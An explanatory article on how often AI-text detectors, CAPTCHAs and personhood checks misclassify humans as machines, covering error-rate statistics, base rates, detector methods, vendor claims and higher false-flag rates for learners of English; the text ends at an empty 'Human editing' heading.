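# Costs of misclassifying humans as machines in AI detection and personhood checks

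## What counts as mistaking a human for a machine, and how is the error measured?

Schools, publishers, websites and social networks use software to judge whether a person or a machine is behind an essay, a page visit or an account. Demand for these checks has grown with the amount of machine output. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of pages on the crawlable web contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from near zero before 2022. A check produces a false positive when it classes a real person as a machine, or a person's own work as machine-made, and a false negative when it passes a machine as human.

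### The checks, and the ways a person can fail them

An AI-text detector is software that estimates from the text alone whether a language model wrote it. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a typical case in which a biology student hands in a fluent, orderly essay, the instructor pastes it into a detector, and a few seconds later the screen shows "98% AI-generated".

Websites check visitors by their activity rather than their writing. A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking the traffic lights out of a grid of photographs. Many sites also use network, device and behaviour signals to compute a bot score, a hidden estimate of how likely a visitor is to be a program. Social networks run similar checks on accounts. On 25 March 2026, Reddit announced that it would ask for human verification from accounts whose behaviour looks automated (PPC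 Land, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), users will not have to disclose their real-world identity. A member whose posting pattern resembles a script's may still have to prove that they are human.

Proof of personhood goes further by requiring someone to show that they are a real person and, usually, that they have not enrolled before. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a digital certificate for this purpose in *Personhood credentials*. One possible issuer they suggest is a state that offers the certificate to everyone with a tax identification number. An issuer gives each eligible person at most one certificate, and the holder can use it without revealing who they are. An anonymous forum could then allow one verified account per holder.

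A real person can lose out in different ways. The student with the 98% essay has received a wrong verdict if they wrote it themselves. A visitor who cannot see the photographs in a CAPTCHA cannot pass the test, even if the software has not misclassified their behaviour. A resident without a tax number cannot enrol at all in the scheme just described. Adler and colleagues list equitable access among the risks that designers of such schemes have to manage.

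The usual error statistics measure wrong verdicts reasonably well but the other two losses poorly. A visitor who gives up on a puzzle can leave the same trace in a server log as a bot that failed it, and someone who could not enrol leaves no trace. If a hypothetical personhood scheme wrongly rejected 1% of its enrolled users and 5% of the population could not enrol, the operator would report an error rate of 1%, even though the scheme would shut out nearly 6% of people.

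### Error rates and what a flag is worth

For wrong verdicts the definitions are standard, and Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, set them out for text. A detector gives each text a score *s*, higher when the text looks more machine-made, and declares "machine" when the score reaches a threshold *τ*. Then:

- false positive rate = Pr(*s* ≥ *τ*, given that a human wrote the text)
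- false negative rate = Pr(*s* < *τ*, given that a machine wrote the text)

Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate, but it raises the false negative rate or, at best, leaves that rate unchanged. Where to set the threshold depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

Measuring either rate requires texts of known origin. For human writing, researchers mostly use older texts, such as the 1,992 passages from before 2020 that Jabarian and Imas used. Recent writing is much harder to use. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran the commercial detector Pangram on published research abstracts. It flagged none from 2013–15 but 14.9% of those from 2023–25. They do not call the 14.9% a false positive rate, because some of the recent authors may have used AI and nobody recorded which ones did.

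Sample size matters too, especially when the observed error is zero. The research group Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 human passages, and neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any. If all 495 passages were independent, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6% at the 95% confidence level. But the passages came from only 99 authors, and Epoch AI notes that several passages by one author are not fully independent. Counting each author as a single observation, the most pessimistic treatment, raises the upper limit to about 3%.

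When a detector flags an essay, the instructor wants to know how likely it is that a machine wrote it. This probability is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are machine-made. The false positive rate is the share of human essays that the detector flags. Even a perfect measurement of that rate is not enough to determine the positive predictive value, which also depends on the base rate, the share of all checked cases that are machine-made.

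Suppose a detector that catches 90% of AI text and has a 1% false positive rate checks 10,000 essays. If 10% of the essays are AI-written, it catches 900 of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 human essays. If only 1% are AI-written, it catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 human essays, so more than half of its flags are false.

| Share of essays that are AI-written | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | All flags | Positive predictive value |
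|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 189 | 48% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 990 | 91% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 70 | 2,770 | 97% |

When AI text is rare, a less accurate detector's flags are much less reliable. Schnell gives the example of a detector with a 5% false positive rate and 95% sensitivity (the share of AI text it catches). If 1% of the texts are AI-written, only about 16% of its flags are correct.

As AI writing becomes more common, a larger share of flags is correct, but the number of human essays wrongly flagged falls only slightly, and only because there are fewer human essays to check. A school could truthfully report that 97% of its flags are right and still have wrongly flagged 70 students.

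High base rates now occur in practice. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on applications to an American master's programme in public policy that prohibits AI use. In the 2025 cycle, it classed 29% of essays as AI-written, and 56% of applicants had submitted at least one such essay. A classroom with supervised writing might instead have a base rate near that in the top row of the table, and an instructor usually does not know which row applies.

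Detectors can help estimate the base rate if their error rates are known. In the middle row, the detector flags 9.9% of all essays. Subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by the difference between the flag rates for machine and human essays gives (0.099 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 10%, the true share of machine essays. Visokay and colleagues apply a far more elaborate version of this correction to the web, with separate error rates by language, type of site and text length. The correction works for populations, but it does not identify which of the 990 flagged essays are the 90 human ones.

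Schnell points out that the "98%" on the instructor's screen need not be the probability that AI wrote the essay. It might be a rescaled model score, or the fraction of sentences that look machine-written. Even if the developer calibrated it as a probability, the calibration assumed a base rate, perhaps half human and half AI, that may be very different from the actual mix of essays in the class.

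### Repeated checks

Most students face more than one check. If errors are independent and each check has false positive rate *a*, the chance of at least one false flag in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*. Ten assignments a year for four years makes 40 checks. Over those 40 checks, an honest student has a 33% chance of at least one false flag if the rate is 1%, and a 0.4% chance if it is 0.01%.

The admissions data show this build-up. Each applicant wrote at least five essays, and those from 2020 predate ChatGPT, so Isley and colleagues can treat flags on them as errors. On the loosest reading of GPTZero's verdicts, 1.4% of the 2020 essays were false positives, but 6.4% of the applicants had at least one. If errors were independent across five essays, 6.8% of applicants would have had at least one, so the errors in this pool were spread among applicants almost as evenly as chance would predict.

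In *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, Garland (2026) defines a false positive rate for each student as the probability that the detector flags a piece of that student's own writing. The single rate that a vendor advertises is an average over writers. Someone who works in a second language, or in a discipline with stock phrasing, may write prose that is close to AI output and will probably continue to do so, so their own rate may be higher than the advertised one.

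Garland makes this exact with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources assign to the same set of texts. If a student's writing is within distance *δ* of AI output, any detector that catches a share *β* of AI text must flag at least *β* − *δ* of that student's work. With *β* = 0.80 and *δ* = 0.05, the detector must flag at least three in four of the student's essays. The inequality is sound, but nobody has measured how many students write that close to AI output, and Garland offers the numbers only as an illustration. The low rates in the admissions data suggest that such writers were rare in that pool, assuming the detector catches most AI text.

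In other data, false positives cluster strongly. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays written by non-native speakers. The average false positive rate was 61.3%, and all seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays. If the detectors had erred independently at that rate, all seven would have flagged only about three essays in common. The 18 essays had markedly low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict their words. Those detectors are old, and neither dataset follows one writer through years of coursework, which would be needed to measure a student's cumulative risk.

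An average false positive rate doesn't show how the errors are distributed among people. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 students each submit 40 essays they wrote themselves to a detector with an average false positive rate of 1%, which produces about 4,000 false flags. If the errors are independent and equally likely for every essay, roughly 3,300 students receive at least one false flag, and most of those receive exactly one. If instead all the errors fall on 500 students whose personal rate is 20%, the average is still 1%, but those students receive about eight false flags each and the other 9,500 receive none.

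A second flag is weaker confirmation of the first when a detector often misflags the student's writing, though a disciplinary panel might well treat it as confirmation. The chance of two false flags on two essays is 1 in 10,000 for a student with a 1% false-positive rate, but 1 in 25 for a student with a 20% rate. A second detector is a better test only if it makes different mistakes. Visokay and colleagues declined to count the commercial Pangram 4 as independent of an open version of Pangram because the two detectors' errors were too closely correlated.

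### When a person has used some AI

All of this arithmetic assumes that each essay is either human or machine-made, but much writing is now a mix of the two. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a large share of requests to language models ask for edits to the user's own text. Schnell's examples of mixed writing include a writer who has AI correct only the grammar, one who accepts an AI outline but writes every sentence, and one who supplies the argument, receives a machine draft and rebuilds every paragraph. Whether a flag on any of these is a false positive depends on what "AI-written" means. It could mean that a machine chose some of the words, chose most of them, or supplied the main argument.

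The false positive rate depends heavily on whether a human's text still counts as human after AI refines it. Karr and colleagues took 306 abstracts from 2013–15 and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash refine each one. Pangram flagged none of the originals and 64% of the refined versions, about 197 texts. If AI wording makes a text machine-made, these flags are all correct and the false positive rate is zero. But if the text still belongs to the scientist who did the work and wrote the first version, they are all errors, and the rate over the 612 texts is 32%. The same change in definition raises GPTZero's rate from zero to 19%. However, the prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human-like, and did not limit it to grammar, so a strict reader could fairly call the result machine-worded.

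Detectors also flag human texts after lighter edits. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, had language models polish 300 human texts to varying degrees. After "extremely minor" edits by Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, Pangram flagged 43% of the texts and GPTZero 65%. Some detectors flagged texts at similar rates regardless of how much the model had edited them. One flagged 48% of texts with minor polish and 52% of those with major polish.

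Developers have responded with finer categories. Pangram 3.0, The Decoder reported, sorts text into fully human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and fully AI-generated. Spelling and grammar fixes count as light assistance. These categories help only if the user doesn't merge them. Karr and colleagues tested a later version, Pangram 3.2, but converted its score to a yes or no with a cutoff of 0.5, as a busy school might, and got the 64% above.

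*Style as a Confound* (2026) compares academic manuscripts with their professionally edited versions and finds that human editing can also affect detector outputs. So even under a rule that forbids all AI help, polished prose is not reliable evidence of AI use.

Even for text that is certainly human, the measured error rate depends on which verdicts count as an accusation. GPTZero can return "AI", "mixed" or "human", each with a confidence level. On the 2020 admissions essays, Isley and colleagues found a false positive rate of 0.1% when they counted only high-confidence "AI" verdicts, and 1.4% when they counted every "AI" or "mixed" verdict. Among the 2025 applicants, the share with at least one flagged essay rises from 56% under the narrower count to 76% under the broader one. Some of the applicants flagged only under the broader count presumably used AI for part of an essay, which this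 programme forbids but another might allow.

Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, reports that the position-paper track of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rejected without review the 18% of submissions that the AI-text detector Pangram classed as fully AI-generated, and treated another 13% differently. A researcher who had a model rewrite their own argument could be in either group. Rejecting that researcher's paper would be a false positive if the organisers meant to exclude machine-made arguments, but not if they meant to exclude machine-made prose.

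## How do AI-text detectors work, and how often do they flag human writing?

Some AI-text detectors measure how predictable a text's words are to a language model, while most commercial ones are neural networks trained on large collections of human and AI-generated text. The best detectors now very rarely flag the kinds of human writing that researchers have tested most, but some free ones flag most human writing as AI-generated.

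### Predictability

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picking one, usually a likely one. Its output therefore tends to consist of tokens that another language model would also rate as likely. A perplexity detector runs a language model over a finished text, records the probability of each token given the ones before it, and labels the text machine-written if the tokens were likely enough on average.

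For a text of *N* words, in which the model gave the *i*-th word the probability *p*ᵢ:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

A perplexity of 10 means that the words were as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 10 equally likely options.

Here are two sentences that a person might write, both beginning "I look". The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Continuation of "I look …" | Probability of each word in turn | Perplexity |
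|---|---|---|
| forward to hearing from you | 0.8, 0.95, 0.5, 0.95, 0.9 | 1.3 |
| ridiculous in borrowed wedding shoes | 0.01, 0.2, 0.001, 0.002, 0.05 | 87 |

A detector that flags any text with a perplexity under 10 would flag the first sentence, although the person only used a set phrase. Real detectors average over many more words, so one stock phrase has little effect on the result. But a cover letter or a lab report can consist largely of such phrases, which keeps the average low, so a detector may flag it even though a person wrote it.

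*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) points out that perplexity methods also fail on human documents that were in a language model's training data, such as the Declaration of Independence. A model trained on many copies of the Declaration can predict almost every word of it.

Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much perplexity varies across a text. The assumption is that people mix plain sentences with odd ones, while models write more evenly. The original GPTZero combined the two measures, and according to Epoch AI, the current version still relies on both. Measuring burstiness does little to protect the writer of a formulaic report from being flagged, because a run of stock sentences is both predictable and even.

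### Comparing a text with its alternatives

Perplexity depends on the subject as well as the writer. A machine-written story about a beekeeping astronaut contains many unlikely words and may pass as human, whereas a tenancy notice contains hardly any, whoever wrote it. Several methods try to correct for this by comparing the text with other texts that could have been written instead.

DetectGPT, from 2023, uses a second language model to produce many versions of a text, each with a few words changed, and compares their probabilities with that of the original. If the changes consistently make the text less probable, the original probably came from a machine. Changes to human text lower the probability less consistently.

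Fast-DetectGPT, a later method, replaces the rewriting with a calculation. At each position, a language model already supplies odds for every possible word. The detector works out what log-probability the text would have if chance picked every word according to those odds, and computes:

*d* = (ln *P*(text) − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *P*(text) is the probability of the actual words, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability under chance picks. A high *d* means that the actual words are more likely than chance picks would be, which the detector treats as a sign of machine writing. One model can supply both the odds for the chance picks and the probabilities, or two models can supply one each.

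Binoculars, a detector from 2024, uses two language models. Visokay and colleagues, who ran it on web pages, describe its score as the ratio of a text's perplexity to its cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. An unusual subject raises both quantities, so it changes the ratio less than it changes perplexity alone.

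These corrections help with odd subjects, but not with conventional sentences such as "I look forward to hearing from you". If a word's surprise is −ln *p*, where *p* is its predicted probability, the five words after "I look" have an average surprise of 0.22. Words drawn at random according to their probabilities would average 0.38 if each position had only one alternative word, and more if there were more alternatives. The sentence's surprise is at most 59% of what random draws would give, because the person kept choosing the most likely word. A method that looks for such choices will still tend to flag people who write conventionally.

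### Trained classifiers

The other approach is to train a neural network on examples. Developers collect texts they know to be human-written or machine-written, and training adjusts the network's weights until its scores separate the two. Pangram and Originality.ai work this way. Emi and Spero report that a classifier OpenAI released in 2023 did too, and that OpenAI withdrew it the same year because of its low accuracy.

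A network trained like this can separate its examples by topic and learn nothing about authorship, for instance if the human examples are restaurant reviews and the machine examples are essays. Pangram's developers therefore pair each human text with what they call a synthetic mirror. For a two-star review of a café, they ask a language model to write a two-star review of the same café at the same length.

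Detectors can still learn shortcuts. Emi (2025), in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, recalls an early version of Pangram that did very well on Wikipedia articles set aside from its training data but badly on articles that staff had collected by hand. The dataset had garbled the phonetic spellings of names in the human articles, and the network had learned to use the garbling as a sign of human writing.

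Adding more random training examples also eventually stops helping, because most of them resemble text the network can already classify. Emi and Spero found that accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 examples per kind of writing, and that even a million examples in total did not raise it above 98%.

Their remedy is hard-negative mining. A "negative" is a human text, which should get a negative result, and a "hard" one is a human text that the detector gets wrong. The procedure has four steps:

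1. Train a first version on about 40,000 examples from each kind of writing.
2. Run it on a pool of some 24 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. Given their age, the developers treat every flag as an error.
3. Take up to 10,000 of the wrongly flagged texts from each kind of writing, and have a language model write a mirror for each.
4. Add the flagged texts and their mirrors to the training set, retrain, and repeat for as long as the detector improves.

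The mirrors matter here too, because without them the network could learn to label as human any text that resembles the flagged ones, including machine-written text on the same subjects.

Mining cut the false positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02% on human documents that the developers had kept out of the pool, and from 5.34% to 0.05% on Wikipedia articles. These are the company's own measurements, but the mechanism is plausible, and independent tests of Pangram (below) are mostly consistent with them.

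Mining can only correct errors on kinds of writing that the pool contains. Of the pool's 28 million documents, including those kept back for testing, 15 million were reviews and only 23,000 were student writing, too few to mine. An unfamiliar genre can lead to false flags. For example, a version of Pangram trained without any email flagged 0.8% of the messages in the archive of Enron, the collapsed energy company. After being retrained on most of the archive, the detector made no errors on 1,000 messages held out of training.

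Developers can also make a classifier less likely to flag human writing in general. Emi says that Pangram's training penalises flagging a human document much more heavily than missing a machine-written one. The company also does not release any version that flags the Declaration of Independence.

### Prompting a general-purpose model

Someone without a detector can paste a text into a chatbot and ask who wrote it. Until recently this worked poorly. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 language models the same instructions and one document at a time, with no web access. GPT-4o, from 2024, judged who wrote the prose with 55% accuracy, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%.

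Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of 9,687 English documents known to be written by people, and the detector Pangram 4.1 flagged none. Bradley Emi, who co-founded Pangram, co-wrote the paper that reports these results. Cheaper models flagged human writing much more often. In a smaller sample, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), flagged about 14% of fully human documents and 44% of texts that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. An instructor who asks a chatbot whether a text is machine-written may be using either kind of model.

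Unlike most detectors, these models explain their verdicts, though the explanations can mislead. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text predated language models. To check whether such dates give away the answer in tests that use old human writing, Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026. The leading models changed at most four verdicts, no more than when they were simply run twice.

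### Tests on human writing

Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and one free one on 1,992 human passages: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. The free detector, RoBERTa, is a small network that OpenAI trained in 2020 on the output of GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They compared these with passages on the same topics and of similar length, written by four language models from 2025. For each detector and genre, Jabarian and Imas picked the threshold with the largest gap between the share of AI text caught and the share of human text flagged.

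| Human passages flagged | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 53% |
| Résumés | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 69% |
| News | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 78% |
| Blogs | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 65% |
| Amazon reviews | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 31% |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 52% |

These results are best cases because the thresholds were fitted to the same passages used in the test. With a single threshold of 0.5 for all genres, Pangram flagged no human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and RoBERTa 95%. At that threshold, however, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, while Pangram missed 2%.

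GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% of human passages, about 14, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so all of them scored above 0.9. Raising the threshold reduces false positives only if some wrongly flagged texts have middling scores, and modern detectors give few of those. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a particular flag is right.

Epoch AI's test used 495 passages of about 500 words, all written before 2022 by established bloggers, short-story writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), including 16 of the 165 passages of fiction (10%). Jabarian and Imas found that Originality.ai flagged 0.3% of novel excerpts, but they used a different version of the detector, and their novels all dated from before 2000. A vendor's error rate for fiction may therefore not apply to a particular writer's fiction.

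Epoch AI also measured how often the detectors missed AI-written text. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each wrote one passage per author from a simple prompt, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. The detectors missed at most 2 of these 297 passages. Epoch AI also showed each model five real passages by each author and told it to imitate the author's style in a new one. Of these 297 passages, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, with 24% to 29% missed, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini. Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts as misses. Counting them as catches would lower the miss rates to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero.

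Originality.ai flagged 10% of human fiction and missed 5% of imitated fiction, but it flagged only 1% of human science and missed 29% of imitated science. One would expect this pattern if a single threshold were strict for fiction and lenient for science. Pangram and GPTZero flagged no human fiction and missed almost no imitated fiction, so better detectors can reduce both kinds of error at once.

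Published authors are not typical of the people who face these checks. The applicants whose admissions essays Isley and colleagues studied are closer, since they were ordinary people writing for a real deadline. In the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have played much part, GPTZero labeled 0.1% to 0.3% of essays "AI" with high confidence, and Pangram labeled 0.1% or fewer "AI". When "mixed" verdicts are included, Pangram flagged 1.4% to 2.8% of essays, and between 6% and 12% of applicants had at least one flagged essay. Neither detector returned a "mixed" verdict on Epoch AI's human passages, but those results on famous writers' work are a poor guide for a school that treats "mixed" as grounds for suspicion.

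In the largest test, Visokay and colleagues took two free detectors, Binoculars and an open version of Pangram, and set their thresholds so that each flagged 1% of human benchmark texts. They then ran both on 1.34 million English web pages from before 2022, when almost nothing on the web was machine-written. Binoculars flagged 3.0% of the pages and open Pangram flagged 4.5%. Open Pangram's errors clustered within websites, which suggests that it was reacting to page templates rather than prose. It flagged 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language.

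However, the two detectors rarely flagged the same page by mistake. Both flagged 5,278 of about 1.77 million pages (here including the mixed-language ones), close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. At least on web pages, a predictability score and a trained classifier can therefore be used to check each other in a way that two similar detectors cannot.

The commercial Pangram 4 flagged 2 of the old pages in a random sample of 20,100, counting "mixed" verdicts as flags. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 pages in the same sample, and Pangram 4 flagged none of those.

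### What a count of zero proves

Several of these tests found no false positives at all. If a detector's true false positive rate is *p*, the chance that it flags none of *n* independent human texts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The limit for Epoch AI's 495 passages is 0.6% because a detector that wrongly flags 6 texts in 1,000 would still have a one-in-twenty chance of wrongly flagging none in a test of that size.

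Small tests that find no errors are common. *Synthetic Sources* (2026), an audit of the pages that AI search engines cite, first ran Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from the public benchmark RAID and found no errors. It reported a "zero false positive rate", but with only 200 texts, the true rate could still be 1.5%.

| Test | Detector | Human texts | Flagged | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
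| *Synthetic Sources* | Pangram, GPTZero | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Karr and colleagues, abstracts from 2013–15 | Pangram, GPTZero | 306 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram, GPTZero | 495 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | Pangram | 1,992 | 0 | 0.15% |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 9,687 | 0 | 0.03% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pangram 4 | 20,100 | 2 | 0.03% |

The limits in the last column assume that the texts are independent, but often they are not. If a detector errs on one passage by an author with an unusual style, it is more likely to err on that author's other passages. If there are *m* passages per author, and errors on two passages by the same author have correlation *ρ*, then *n* passages carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Epoch AI used five passages per author, so with *ρ* = 0.5 its 495 passages are equivalent to about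 165 independent ones, and the limit is 1.8%. The two limits given earlier, 0.6% and 3%, correspond to *ρ* = 0 and *ρ* = 1. The true limit lies somewhere in that range, because *ρ* can't be estimated from a test in which the detector made no errors.

The calculation also accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes the tested texts are a random sample of the texts that matter, but 99 well-known authors are not a random sample of students. Testing more passages by similar authors would lower the limit without making the sample representative of students.

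### What vendors claim

Vendors report lower false positive rates than most outside tests can confirm. Emi puts Pangram's overall rate at about 1 in 10,000, based on the company's internal tests. The claimed rate varies by genre, from 0.004% for academic essays to 0.05% for poems and 0.23% for recipes. Emi also cites rivals' published claims of 0.51% for Turnitin on academic writing, 1% for GPTZero and 0.2% for Copyleaks. Emi estimates that a university receiving 100,000 human-written papers a year would get about 500 false flags from Turnitin and 4 from Pangram.

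By the rule above, an outsider would need about 75,000 human-written essays with no false flags to confirm a rate of 0.004%. No independent test of student essays comes near that size. The best outside evidence for Pangram's overall claim of 1 false flag in 10,000 is the web sample, where 2 of 20,100 pages were flagged, which matches the claimed rate. The "mixed" verdicts on admissions essays suggest that coursework could be harder to classify than web pages.

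Vendors' tests of their competitors deserve more suspicion. Emi says GPTZero had a false positive rate of 2.01% on Pangram's own benchmark, twice what GPTZero claimed. In the outside tests, GPTZero's rate was 0.7% on Jabarian and Imas's passages and zero on Epoch AI's. The tests used different texts and different versions of GPTZero, so the 2.01% may have been correct for Pangram's benchmark, but a company can choose which benchmark to publish.

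Pangram's developers are fairly open about its weaknesses. Emi advises against using it on very short answers, bullet-point lists, mathematics, template-based writing or instruction manuals. Emi and Spero "strongly discourage" using it as the only evidence of misconduct.

### What the test sets leave out

The human passages in the tests by Jabarian and Imas and by Epoch AI are mostly finished prose in English, much of it by professionals. Neither set includes essays by people still learning English, whose writing some early detectors flagged at very high rates.

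Short texts are harder to classify because there are fewer words to average over. Jabarian and Imas ran a separate test on about 160 human passages of under 50 words, a length common on job boards and social media. Depending on the genre, Pangram flagged up to 2.5% of them and GPTZero up to 3.3%. Originality.ai returned no score for some of them. In Visokay and colleagues' sample of old web pages, Binoculars flagged 6.9% of the shortest pages (500 to 900 characters) and 1.3% of the longest. Open Pangram instead flagged more of the longest pages (5.9%) than of the shortest (3.7%), perhaps because long pages contain more template text.

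AI-polished drafts are also missing. Whether flagging one is an error depends on the definition of "human", which varies between benchmarks. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, including their most lightly edited texts, in which the model changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. Desai and colleagues therefore did not score Pangram on edited text, so its near-perfect results in that study do not cover cases such as a student asking a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph.

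In other languages, results depend heavily on the tool. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused* (2026) tests detectors on Kazakh, for which a school is likely to use whatever detector it can download. One widely downloaded detector flagged 81.4% of human passages and generally gave human text higher "machine" scores than machine text, so no threshold would make it useful. Detectors based on token probabilities, with thresholds set to flag 1% of human Kazakh text, flagged 0.6% to 1.4% of new human passages but missed much of the machine text. Two multilingual classifiers, at the default threshold of 0.5, flagged 7.6% and 9.9% of human passages.

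Commercial detectors may do much better. The sample on which Pangram 4 made two errors included 4,724 pages without English, so its false positive rate on those pages was at most 0.04%. But that figure combines many languages, and a language with few speakers online could have a much higher rate without noticeably changing the overall rate.

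## Which writers are flagged more often than others?

The strongest evidence of unequal treatment concerns people who write in English as a second language, though most of it comes from tests of early or free detectors. A detector's average error rate only loosely limits the rate for any one group. If one group wrote a share *w* of the human texts in a test, and the detector wrongly flagged a share *a* of all the human texts, that group's rate could be as high as *a*/*w*. For example, if the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of the human texts and the group wrote 5% of them, the group's rate could be as high as 2%.

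### Learners of English

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment with 91 essays mentioned earlier. The essays, all from 2020 or earlier, were answers to the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and came from a Chinese educational forum. The researchers compared them with 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The seven detectors, which included early versions of GPTZero and Originality.ai, wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American essays. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 (97.8%) were flagged by at least one detector.

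Liang and colleagues suspected that the learners' essays were flagged because of their limited vocabulary, since common words are easy for a language model to predict. To test this, they asked ChatGPT to reword the TOEFL essays with a native speaker's vocabulary, and the average flag rate fell from 61% to 12%. When they had ChatGPT simplify the wording of the American essays to resemble a non-native speaker's, the rate rose from 5% to 57%.

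ChatGPT had chosen some of the words in both reworded sets, so many of the flags on the simplified American essays were arguably correct. But that doesn't explain the TOEFL result, because the detectors were about five times as likely to flag a learner's own essay as the version ChatGPT had improved.

The comparison between native and non-native writers is less convincing than the rewording experiment. The two sets of essays differed in the writers' ages, the tasks and the setting. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, notes that all 91 TOEFL essays were under 150 words. Length may therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, since changing the word choices alone removed most of the flags.

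Liang and colleagues did not test Turnitin's detector. According to The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023), more than 16,000 academic institutions were using the company's software at the time. Turnitin responded with its own study of native and non-native writers, with up to 2,000 texts from each group in each of two length ranges, 150 to 300 words and 300 words or more. On the longer texts, both groups' false positive rates were slightly above the company's 1% target, and the gap between them was small and not statistically significant. On the shorter texts, the rates were well above the target and the gap was larger. Turnitin's detector does not score submissions under 300 words.

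This result rules out anything like the 2023 gap for Turnitin's longer texts, but it doesn't show that the two rates are equal. With 2,000 texts per group, the difference between 20 false flags for native writers and 30 for learners would not be statistically significant, although the learners' rate would be 50% higher. Most of the learners' texts were also short school-level tasks, because Turnitin had no comparable collection of university work.

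Summaries of the field still reflect the early results. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review concerning medical students, reports that detectors flagged a median of 55.7% of non-native writing and 3.2% of native writing across six experiments. A larger test of other detectors found much smaller gaps.

In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) ran that test with 16 publicly available detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by English learners. Most of the detectors were more likely to class learners' essays as machine-written. For four, the effect was statistically significant and strong enough for Stowe and colleagues to call it meaningful. Pindrop, their employer, describes the effect of learner status as usually small.

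Three of those four detectors were also bad at telling machine-written essays from human ones. Stowe and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a detector scores a random machine-written essay above a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5. The three had accuracies of 0.26, 0.48 and 0.67. The most accurate detector, Desklib, reached 0.99, and on average it scored learners' essays only 0.001 higher than other students' essays. A detector that can't recognise machine writing must base its scores on something else, which in these cases may have included simple English.

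Detectors trained for one exam may also do well. Jiang, a research scientist at the testing organisation ETS, reports that detectors built for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, were close to 100% accurate. If non-native writers wrote a good share of the test essays, then by the *a*/*w* rule the detectors can't have made many errors on their work.

*Who Writes What* (2025), which uses essays by Asian learners of English and matching texts from 12 language models, reports that proficiency and language environment can affect detection errors more than the choice of model does. A fluent second-language writer may therefore be much less likely to be wrongly flagged than a beginner, and an average for all non-native writers would hide this difference.

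### Human editing

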